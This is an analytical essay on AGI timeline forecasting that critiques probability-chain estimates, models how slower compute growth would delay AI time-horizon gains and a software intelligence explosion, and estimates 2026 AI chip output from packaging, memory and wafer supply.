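The last five figures are the chances that particular events won't delay AGI past 2043, whether or not the events happen. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a severe depression happens once in 200 years, which means about a 10 per cent chance in 20 years. They give a depression an even chance of delaying AGI past 2043, so the risk of such a delay is 5 per cent. The war they worry about most is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because they expect the resulting sanctions to stop most of the world's production of AI chips.

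Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figure for chips and power covers a huge range of possible needs. If AGI takes about 100,000 silicon wafers, they think manufacturing will be easy. If it takes a billion, they think the investment will be nearly impossible to make in time. Yet raising this figure to 100 per cent would only increase the final probability from 0.4 to about 0.9 per cent.

The running cost matters far more, and it depends on a guess about how much computation a human brain performs, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. They give an 80 per cent chance that AGI will need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. They judge the computers of 2023 to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expect at most a hundredfold improvement in 15 years. Combining these ranges gives a 16 per cent chance that the running cost will fall far enough.

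By this estimate, it would take 50,000 to 500,000 H100s running at top speed to match one brain, and all the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025 would match 30 to 300 people. Cotra's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for the first 30 years of life is about 10¹⁵ per second, or roughly half of one H100. These two careful hardware-based forecasts disagree about the same quantity by a factor of at least 100,000, and more precision about factories can't make up for that.

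### Do such chains always come out too low?

The product of ten probabilities is small unless every one of them is high. If each step has a probability of 0.8, the product is 11 per cent. At 0.9 it is 35 per cent, and at 0.95 it is 60 per cent. A small change of opinion about each step, from 0.8 to 0.9, therefore triples the result.

In such a chain, slight but consistent pessimism or optimism distorts the result more than larger random errors do. If a forecaster is typically off by 20 per cent on each of ten steps, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, many of the errors cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. If the forecaster is too low by a factor of 1.2 on every step, the errors compound, and the product is too low by a factor of about 6.

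Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that such a framework is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend it by arguing that their steps don't assume any one technical route, and that each probability is conditional on the steps before it. In a world that already has the algorithms and the cheap chips, investors would build chip plants much faster than they do now, so their 46 per cent is well above what they would give for the same growth without those conditions. They also put the risks of war and regulation higher in that world. They invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and predict that few will get above 10 per cent. That would take an average of about 0.8 per step, compared with their 0.58.

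In the online debate about *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the paper's sharpest critic, addressed there as Paul, argues that conditional probabilities don't solve the problem. He objects that most of the steps are not strictly necessary, because good luck in one can make up for bad luck in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. He compares the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by calculating the chance that all five are above average. That gives 1 in 32, about 3 per cent, when the correct answer is one half.

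He makes a similar complaint about war. He argues that a war makes AGI harder and later, so the calculation should treat it as a delay. If AGI would otherwise have come in 2033 and a war delays it by six years, it still comes in 2039. He also asks why the list has so many things that could slow progress and no separate entry for things that could speed it up.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they counted only the most severe events and assumed that many of those would not delay AGI past 2043. They also think that AGI, if it comes by 2043, will probably come near the end of the period, leaving few years to absorb a delay. They say the underlying disagreement is over whether AI will greatly speed up AI research, which Paul expects and they don't. If he is right, they say, their probabilities will look too low and too independent of one another. Paul accepts that account.

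Paul's objection seems right about the structure, but it doesn't apply to every number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got their 16 per cent by combining ranges for software needs and hardware progress, so a favourable value for one can already offset an unfavourable value for the other. Paul withdrew part of his criticism for that reason. But the 16 per cent and the chips-and-power step both depend on how much compute AGI needs, which is unknown. If running costs have fallen below $25 an hour, that amount is probably low, so the world also needs fewer wafers. It is hard to tell whether the 46 per cent fully allows for this.

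A hardware model should treat a shortage as a reduction in quantity. A shortage of memory chips, for example, means fewer chips this year and a later date for AGI. A model that treats "enough memory" as a yes-or-no condition will almost always be too pessimistic, and adding more such conditions makes it worse. These conditions do make sense when the target has a fixed deadline and a fixed scale, as this contest's did, but even then the modeller should work out the quantities first and then estimate how often they are large enough.

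### How past forecasts have done

The AI capability forecasts that have resolved show errors in both directions. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected predictions of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the actual score was in the far upper tail of their predictions. The superforecasters were furthest off, and the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

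Forecasts of self-driving cars erred in the opposite direction. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when the cars would arrive. They grade 27 as too optimistic, and the other four had not yet come due. They may have picked predictions that failed, and some predictions said only "by" a certain year. Still, they attribute the delay to the endless variety of unusual situations on the road and the cost of learning from real driving, and a forecast of chip production would have helped with neither problem. There is also no sign that Steinhardt's forecasters were wrong because they misjudged the chip supply.

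Forecasts of compute itself offer a closer test. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay about the path to AGI extended two simple trends, with compute and algorithms each adding about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2). Together they give tenfold annual growth in effective compute. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard with the same title as the essay, cites an audit that found this pace "roughly supported" by mid-2026. Individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line, which is about six months' growth at the combined rate. That is a good result for a method that doesn't model factories, though the test covered only two years, with no break in supply.

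Cotra's more elaborate model did worse on its date. Astral Codex Ten argues that the model's unusual parts, including the idea of effective compute, held up well. But its date now looks late, largely because Cotra set the growth rate for effective compute too low. Davidson's feedback loop moved the median only ten years earlier. A structural model can do worse than a simple trend extrapolation if one of the trends it uses is wrong.

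The comparison is too uneven to show that extrapolating trends works better. Cotra wrote four years before Aschenbrenner, with much less data, and a date for transformative AI is harder to predict than two years of compute growth.

Forecasters' recent revisions to their AGI timelines have had little to do with hardware. They moved their dates earlier in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released o1 and o3, its first models trained to reason at length. In the second half of 2025 they moved their dates later, in many cases past where they had been before o1, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, moved his AGI forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 over the course of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, AI Futures Project moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it switched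 to METR's newer measurements and added newly tested models.

The world's stock of AI chips grew quickly throughout. Most of these swings came from new evidence about what AI could do, or from new opinions about how to interpret it, although slower assumed growth in compute explained some of AI Futures Project's change in late 2025. A perfect forecast of chip supply would have removed only a small part of the uncertainty about AGI dates in this period. This might not be true of a period in which supply fell short.

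### Is there a fair comparison?

A fair test would compare a trend forecast and a structural forecast of the same thing, made on the same day with the same information and left unrevised until the outcome was known. The test would have to be repeated over several periods, including at least one with a supply problem, because the two methods produce similar forecasts when supply is normal.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. Sarma and colleagues call for independent replication, rival models with different structures, and a shared record of what each model assumes, which suggests that no such test exists yet.

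The closest thing to a test of whether a hardware model makes forecasts more reliable comes from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' inputs to Cotra's model implied a chance of transformative AI by 2070 about nine times as high as the one they gave directly. Forecasts by several methods have since moved towards earlier dates, which favours the higher figure, but the question won't be settled until 2070 unless transformative AI arrives first. Cotra's model also included her own views on how much compute is needed, so the comparison tests those views as well as the hardware modelling.

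Chip supply can be checked much sooner. Dean's April 2025 forecast implied a world stock of about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold and about 16 million were running. Dean did well, but assuming 2.5-fold annual growth from his March 2025 figure would also have done well, giving 20 million. Nine months of uninterrupted growth can't show whether a supply-chain model forecasts better than extrapolating the trend. A year when memory or packaging fell well short of its trend could show the difference, but only if the modeller had predicted the shortfall.

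## How far would slower compute growth move the date?

If growth in compute halved, AI might progress half as fast, or it might hardly slow down. That depends largely on whether more research effort, from people or from AI systems, can make up for missing chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assumed that it can't, and showed that growth in the time horizon would then slow in proportion to growth in compute.

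### From compute growth to horizon growth

The derivation starts with two equations. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute a developer uses for training, and A the efficiency of its algorithms. The horizon depends only on effective compute, the product of A and C:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function.

The other equation describes how methods improve. If E is the compute that the developer uses for experiments, then:

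rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

This has the same form as the equation for hardware research in *GATE*, but with β in place of φ and experimental compute as the only research input.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Writing g for a growth rate, this means that λ × g_E = β × g_A, so:

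g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

If compute growth changes, algorithmic progress moves towards its new rate with a half-life of months, by the estimate of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Effective compute grows at the rate g_C + g_A, so:

g_Y = γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E)

If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, g:

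g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

If γ is constant, halving g halves g_Y. Compute acts through two channels here, because it allows both larger training runs and more experiments.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer that γ is constant because the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. This is weak evidence that compute growth caused the horizon to grow, because research staff and AI budgets also grew exponentially in those years, and a model built on either might have fitted the horizon about as well.

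### A test on two families of models

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker therefore looked for models that differed in compute but not in method. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, and the developers trained the models within each family in nearly the same way. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

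This produced 30 data points. After the researchers removed the average for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation. The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, so the larger models had less text relative to their size. In the models that METR tracks, that ratio has probably stayed closer to constant. The researchers adjusted for this by counting only the compute that a well-balanced training run would have needed to do equally well, which raised the share of variation explained to 94.9 per cent. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if the methods stay the same.

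The line was fairly straight over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker still don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and some curvature remained. If returns to compute are shrinking, a slowdown would cause longer delays. In a version of their forecast that allows for this, the slowdown delays AI reaching one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

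But the test only concerns γ. It provides no evidence that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, and the result relies on that assumption.

### The forecast and what has changed since

To get dates, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that spending after 2030 would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then slows.

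If compute growth slows, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years rather than four, because AI takes longer to become that reliable and so more of the remaining doublings fall after the slowdown begins.

The forecast behind these dates is outdated. It assumed that the horizon doubles every seven months, but METR has measured a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Spending plans have grown too, and the industry now spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. AI could well complete one-month tasks before the slowdown that OpenAI's old plan implied.

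Faster horizon growth is also a problem for the theory. Over the years that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker studied, OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate as the horizon, about 3.3-fold a year. In 2024 and 2025 its total compute grew about fourfold a year, but the share used for research fell. Research compute therefore grew only slightly faster than before, if at all, while the growth rate of the horizon more than doubled. Something else must have contributed, such as the methods for training reasoning models, AI help with research, or changes in METR's tasks. Slower compute growth might still reduce the new rate of horizon growth in proportion, but a forecaster can't assume that the ratio between the two growth rates is fixed.

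Going from METR's 16-hour measurement of May 2026 to a working month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months at four months per doubling. If compute growth halves immediately and the theory is right, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 27 months.

A later slowdown lengthens only the doublings that remain when it starts. The table shows the effect on longer horizons, in months from the 16-hour measurement.

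| Target horizon | Doublings needed | No slowdown | Growth halves at once | Growth halves after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 13.5 | 27 | 13.5 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 | 56 | 32 |
| 100 working years | 13.6 | 54 | 109 | 85 |

If compute growth halves, AGI is delayed by the amount of time that was left when the slowdown began. Someone who thinks AGI needs a one-month horizon can ignore a slowdown that is two years away, but the same slowdown adds two and a half years to the forecast of someone who thinks AGI needs a 100-year horizon.

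### Can research effort replace compute?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked what happens if human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They mistakenly gave labour a weight of 0.67 in research; in the source of that number, an analysis by Anson Ho and Whitfill, 0.67 is the weight of compute. With the weights corrected and compute growing as fast as that analysis estimates, the reduction is about 47 per cent, so the conclusion still holds.

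The result changes much more if algorithmic progress doesn't need growing compute at all. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits recent growth in effective compute into yearly multiples of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. If investment stopped growing, physical compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, which is 31 per cent of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Reaching a one-month horizon would then take 44 months instead of 13.5 if algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion. It would take 22 months if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume when they project the cost of running AI.

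AI systems that do research could make up for even more of the missing compute, because their numbers can grow as fast as software improves, much faster than a company can hire people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, a software improvement lets the same chips support a larger or more capable AI workforce. That workforce finds further improvements, and progress might keep accelerating with no new hardware. This is called a software intelligence explosion.

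Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run an AI workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. That figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. With a tenth of the chips, the estimate would still be two million.

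A large workforce isn't enough for an explosion, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose research labour replaces experimental compute in the equation for algorithmic progress, and this labour grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if r = λ/β is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of published papers or their authors. Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9.

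Chan and colleagues calculate from the average values of λ (1.40) and β (1.01) that each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

The 17-month estimate is less reliable than the estimate of r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. Yet Chan and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work, which would normally put λ below 1. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. The estimates of r are also uncertain, and in two of the three fields the 90 per cent range extends below 1. They may be too high, because they come from years of rapid compute growth, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from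 compute.

### The case for a compute bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace research compute with labour. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly firms shift towards an input when it becomes relatively cheaper.

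If σ is above 1, a growing AI workforce can make up for a fixed stock of chips, and a software explosion is possible. If σ is below 1, the chips cap research effort, however many AI researchers there are. A software explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would eventually have caused an explosion anyway, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

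Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the firms bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller part of their costs. From those figures they estimated that σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other, is 2.58, meaning they do so easily. But training runs also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the latest model became more expensive relative to a researcher. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

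The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a firm could run never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio itself is doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that experiments and unreleased models took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent.

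Much of the dispute is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms make experiments need less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that better algorithms also make the newest models effectively larger, so if useful experiments have to grow with those models, the number of them stays the same. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and AI researchers might find ways to extrapolate more. They agree that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs.

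Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, where labour can partly replace compute and compute has two-thirds of the weight in research. If compute stays fixed, the effective return to research is a third of r. An r of 1.2 to 1.9 therefore gives an effective return of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

Compute can be a bottleneck and still allow a large acceleration in software progress. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), works through a case equivalent to a σ of 0.83, in which even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If σ is 0.5 and labour and compute start with equal weight, the limit is a factor of two. Someone who calls compute a bottleneck could mean either limit.

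Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they improve results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large models. In the extreme case, AI researchers could discover excellent methods but have to wait for enough chips to use them. But developers may have found methods for large models because they expected to have more compute each year. If chips ran short, developers would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

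At least one of the newest models of automated research leaves all this out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines only when AI labour can replace human labour and defers a full account of compute to later work.

### Is the software loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, tried to work out whether AI progress could already accelerate without more compute or more people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Their condition is:

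return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. They estimate that one unit of algorithmic progress, a 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency, adds 6.5 points to the index. The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

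To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model found no clear benefit to engineers, but in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and total research effort rises by less than staff productivity because research needs other inputs too.

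The 15 per cent threshold is sensitive to the assumed growth rates, however. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple each year, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated gain. But research inputs may now be growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

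The gain per point is probably also rising, because the latest models are much more useful than the early ones, which an average over 16 points doesn't show. By Anthropic's own measure, AI did 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People working on the same problem continued to find improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive, but a loop that depends on buying more AI labour would need agents that keep finding improvements for longer.

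The evidence suggests that the software loop can't yet replace growth in compute, but that evidence is much too weak to show that this will still be true in two years.

### Which dates and beliefs depend most on hardware

Hardware matters most to someone who expects AGI well after a slowdown begins and doubts that AI labour can replace experiments. In that person's forecast, halving compute growth roughly doubles the remaining wait. Hardware matters much less to someone who expects AGI within a year or two, before the slowdown could have much effect.

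Hardware still matters to someone who strongly believes in the software loop, because AI systems first have to become good enough to do the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a loop with no growth in compute after that point, but assumes that compute produced half of recent progress. On that assumption, progress would slow by about half if compute stopped growing before then, or by more if algorithmic progress also depends on compute.

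Suppose the loop needs AI that can do a working year of research by itself. Without a slowdown, the loop would start in 28 months by the table's figures. It would start in 32 months if compute growth halves two years from now, and in 56 if it halves now. If the loop then works as Chan and colleagues calculate, progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months later, and changes in the chip supply afterwards have little effect on the date.

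Few forecasters thought such an acceleration likely in August 2025. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. AI has improved quickly since then, so both might give higher figures today. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI can do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Compute growth in OpenAI's 2025 spending plan slows at about the same time. If both dates are about right, a chip shortage in 2027 could delay the start of the loop considerably, while the same shortage in 2030 might come too late to matter.

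## How many AI chips can be made each year?

Whether AI developers run short of chips in 2027 depends mostly on factories that already exist or are under construction. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly twice as many as in the previous three years combined. To sell more, they need more of several inputs, and the scarcest one limits how many they can sell.

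### From lithography machine to server

An AI chip begins as part of a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use it.

TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced processor wafers and cuts them into processors, called dies. The industry names each generation of wafer after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. AI chips sold in 2025 used the 5 and 3 nanometre generations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then mounts processors and stacks of this memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them, a step called advanced packaging.

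Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the finished chips into servers, adding power supplies, cooling and network links. Epoch AI's component data cover production only up to the packaged chip, so they wouldn't show a shortage of server parts.

S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected. TSMC will use the money to invest faster in packaging and 2 nanometre wafers. Epoch AI expects packaging to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The market research firm TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*.

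| Step | Main makers | Output in 2025 | Expansion | Time from this step to sale of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | 3.8 million, including 1.4 million at 3 nanometres | Part of TSMC's $60–64 billion | 8–14 weeks |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion worth | Customers have offered to fund new lines at SK Hynix | 8–16 weeks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month by year-end | 90,000–140,000 a month by the end of 2026 | 6–10 weeks |

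The last column describes production in a plant that is already running, and doesn't include the two years or so it takes to build one.

### Packaging ran short first, then memory

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip output that year.

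Epoch AI estimated what the four companies used by multiplying the number of chips each had made by the parts in each chip. It worked out the number of chips mostly from financial reports and chip prices. It estimated the supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by an estimated price per wafer, and based the supply of memory on Micron's figures for the size of the market. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI took analysts' estimates for the end of each year and drew a straight line between them. It then repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

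A later version, which changed the assumed production times among other things, gives 87 per cent for packaging, 90 per cent for memory and 10 per cent for wafers. Other analysts' figures differ by similar amounts. For example, the research firm SemiAnalysis counts fewer 3 nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2025, and Epoch AI's own quarterly estimates are 4 to 13 per cent higher. Errors of this size are too small to account for the difference between wafers and the other two components.

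It is less certain that AI chip designers' high share of HBM and advanced packaging means a shortage. Hardly anyone else buys either one, so the designers would use most of the supply even in a glut. TSMC's wafer lines were also busy, although a designer who needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them.

The changes during the period are better evidence. The four designers used 98 or 99 per cent of packaging capacity around the start of 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 per cent. Their share of memory rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, partly because American export controls had shut out Chinese buyers. The 97 per cent figure is uncertain because it depends on when Nvidia bought the memory in its inventory, which Epoch AI had to guess. But SK Hynix and Micron had also sold all the HBM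 they could make that year.

### How long the memory shortage may last

Newer chips carry much more memory: Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, and its B300 has 288. Nvidia's use of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nearly tripled in 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole HBM market doubled. In December 2025, a Micron executive said the mismatch between memory supply and demand was the worst he had seen in 25 years.

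Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported in May that all three makers were effectively sold out and that the shortage was expected to last through 2027, without saying who expected this. The date is plausible, because a memory plant begun in mid-2026 would probably open in 2028. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines, which suggests they don't expect the shortage to end soon.

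Besides memory, packaging and advanced wafers may also limit production. TechSoda reports that the shortfall in packaging should shrink from about 20 per cent in early 2026 to 10 per cent by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware gives similar capacity figures in *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, but doubts that the added capacity will bring much relief, because the four largest cloud companies have doubled their capital spending in two years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists TSMC's 3 nanometre wafers and memory among the biggest constraints. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, uses those wafers, and Epoch AI had expected them to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

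The input that limits AI chip production changed from packaging to memory within about a year and may be changing again. A model that includes only the current shortage will soon be wrong. It is safer to calculate how many chips each input allows and take the lowest number.

### Calculating output for 2026

Epoch AI's formulas turn a number of chips into the parts they need. Rearranged, they give the number of chips that each input allows:

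chips allowed by wafers = wafers × chips per wafer × processor yield × packaging yield

chips allowed by packaging = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

chips allowed by memory = gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

Yield is the share of items that work. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package also wastes the processor and memory inside it. The formulas count only the wafers, memory and packaging that AI chip designers can get. Multiplying the smallest of the three results by the speed of one chip relative to an H100 gives output in H100-equivalents.

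TSMC can package 1.02 million wafers in 2026 if its capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 100,000, the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. The four designers would get about 867,000 of them if they keep their recent share of 85 per cent. If every chip resembles a B300, each package holds two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks of 121 square millimetres each. These cover nearly 2,600 square millimetres, so about 16 packages fit on a round wafer. At a packaging yield of 95 per cent, that makes 13.2 million chips.

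A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and Google's newest chips are similar. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, packaging capacity would allow 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

The processors for these chips would need about 620,000 wafers, assuming 64 dies per wafer and a yield of 70 per cent. That is 16 per cent of all advanced wafers made in 2025, but 44 per cent of those made at 3 nanometres. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nanometre wafers than all four AI designers combined, so moving AI chips to 3 nanometres would cause fierce competition for those wafers.

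Memory supply gives a lower figure than packaging. HBM sales in the last quarter of 2025 were $11.2 billion, an annual rate of $44.8 billion. Epoch AI puts the cost of an H200's components at $3,480. If memory makes up 60 per cent of that, its average share across AI chips in 2025, the H200's 141 gigabytes cost about $15 each. At that price, the four designers' 97 per cent share comes to 2.9 billion gigabytes a year, enough for 9.6 million B300s or 24 million H100-equivalents. Memory output would have to average 38 per cent above its late-2025 rate to keep up with packaging.

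These results imply 2026 output of about 24 million H100-equivalents if memory production stayed flat, and about 33 million if it grew enough to match packaging. Growth in the world's stock of chips provides a rough check. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to a stock of 12.6 million in mid-2025, and Li's estimate of 2.6-fold annual growth would bring it to about 33 million by mid-2026. That is 13 million more than at the end of 2025, or a rate of 26 million a year, before any Rubin sales.

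The range leaves out several uncertainties. Using TrendForce's capacity figure raises the packaging limit to 39 million. Chips packaged in the last eight weeks of 2026 won't be sold until 2027, and allowing for this lowers the limit to 31 million. Many chips have less memory than a B300, so the same memory supply would be enough for more chips. But some of those chips are also much slower. Amazon's Trainium2, for example, is only about two-thirds as fast as an H100.

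This method is also risky in a shortage because it measures memory in dollars. If HBM sales rise by half in 2026, some of the increase may come from higher prices, and a forecaster who still assumes $15 a gigabyte would then overestimate the number of chips made.

### Is world compute still doubling every seven months?

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales to get the seven-month doubling time it published in January 2026. The estimated growth rate is 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which corresponds to doubling every six to eight months.

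That interval reflects how closely the quarters follow the line, but not errors in the sales figures themselves. Most estimates for a single chip and quarter have ranges that span about a factor of two. But an error that makes every quarter too high by the same proportion doesn't change the growth rate. The data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, which makes growth look slightly too fast, though Epoch AI thinks the effect is minimal.

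The larger problem is that growth hasn't been constant. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown may just reflect buyers waiting between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

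Two years of growth would multiply quarterly sales by 11 at the older rate and by about six at the newer one. A forecast made in 2026 should start from the newer rate, since the older one includes a surge from a very low base. Growth of 2.5-fold from the 13 million sold in 2025 gives about 33 million for 2026, the same as the packaging calculation. However, based on the supply calculation, memory may prevent this.

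### What is fixed for two years, and what responds to price

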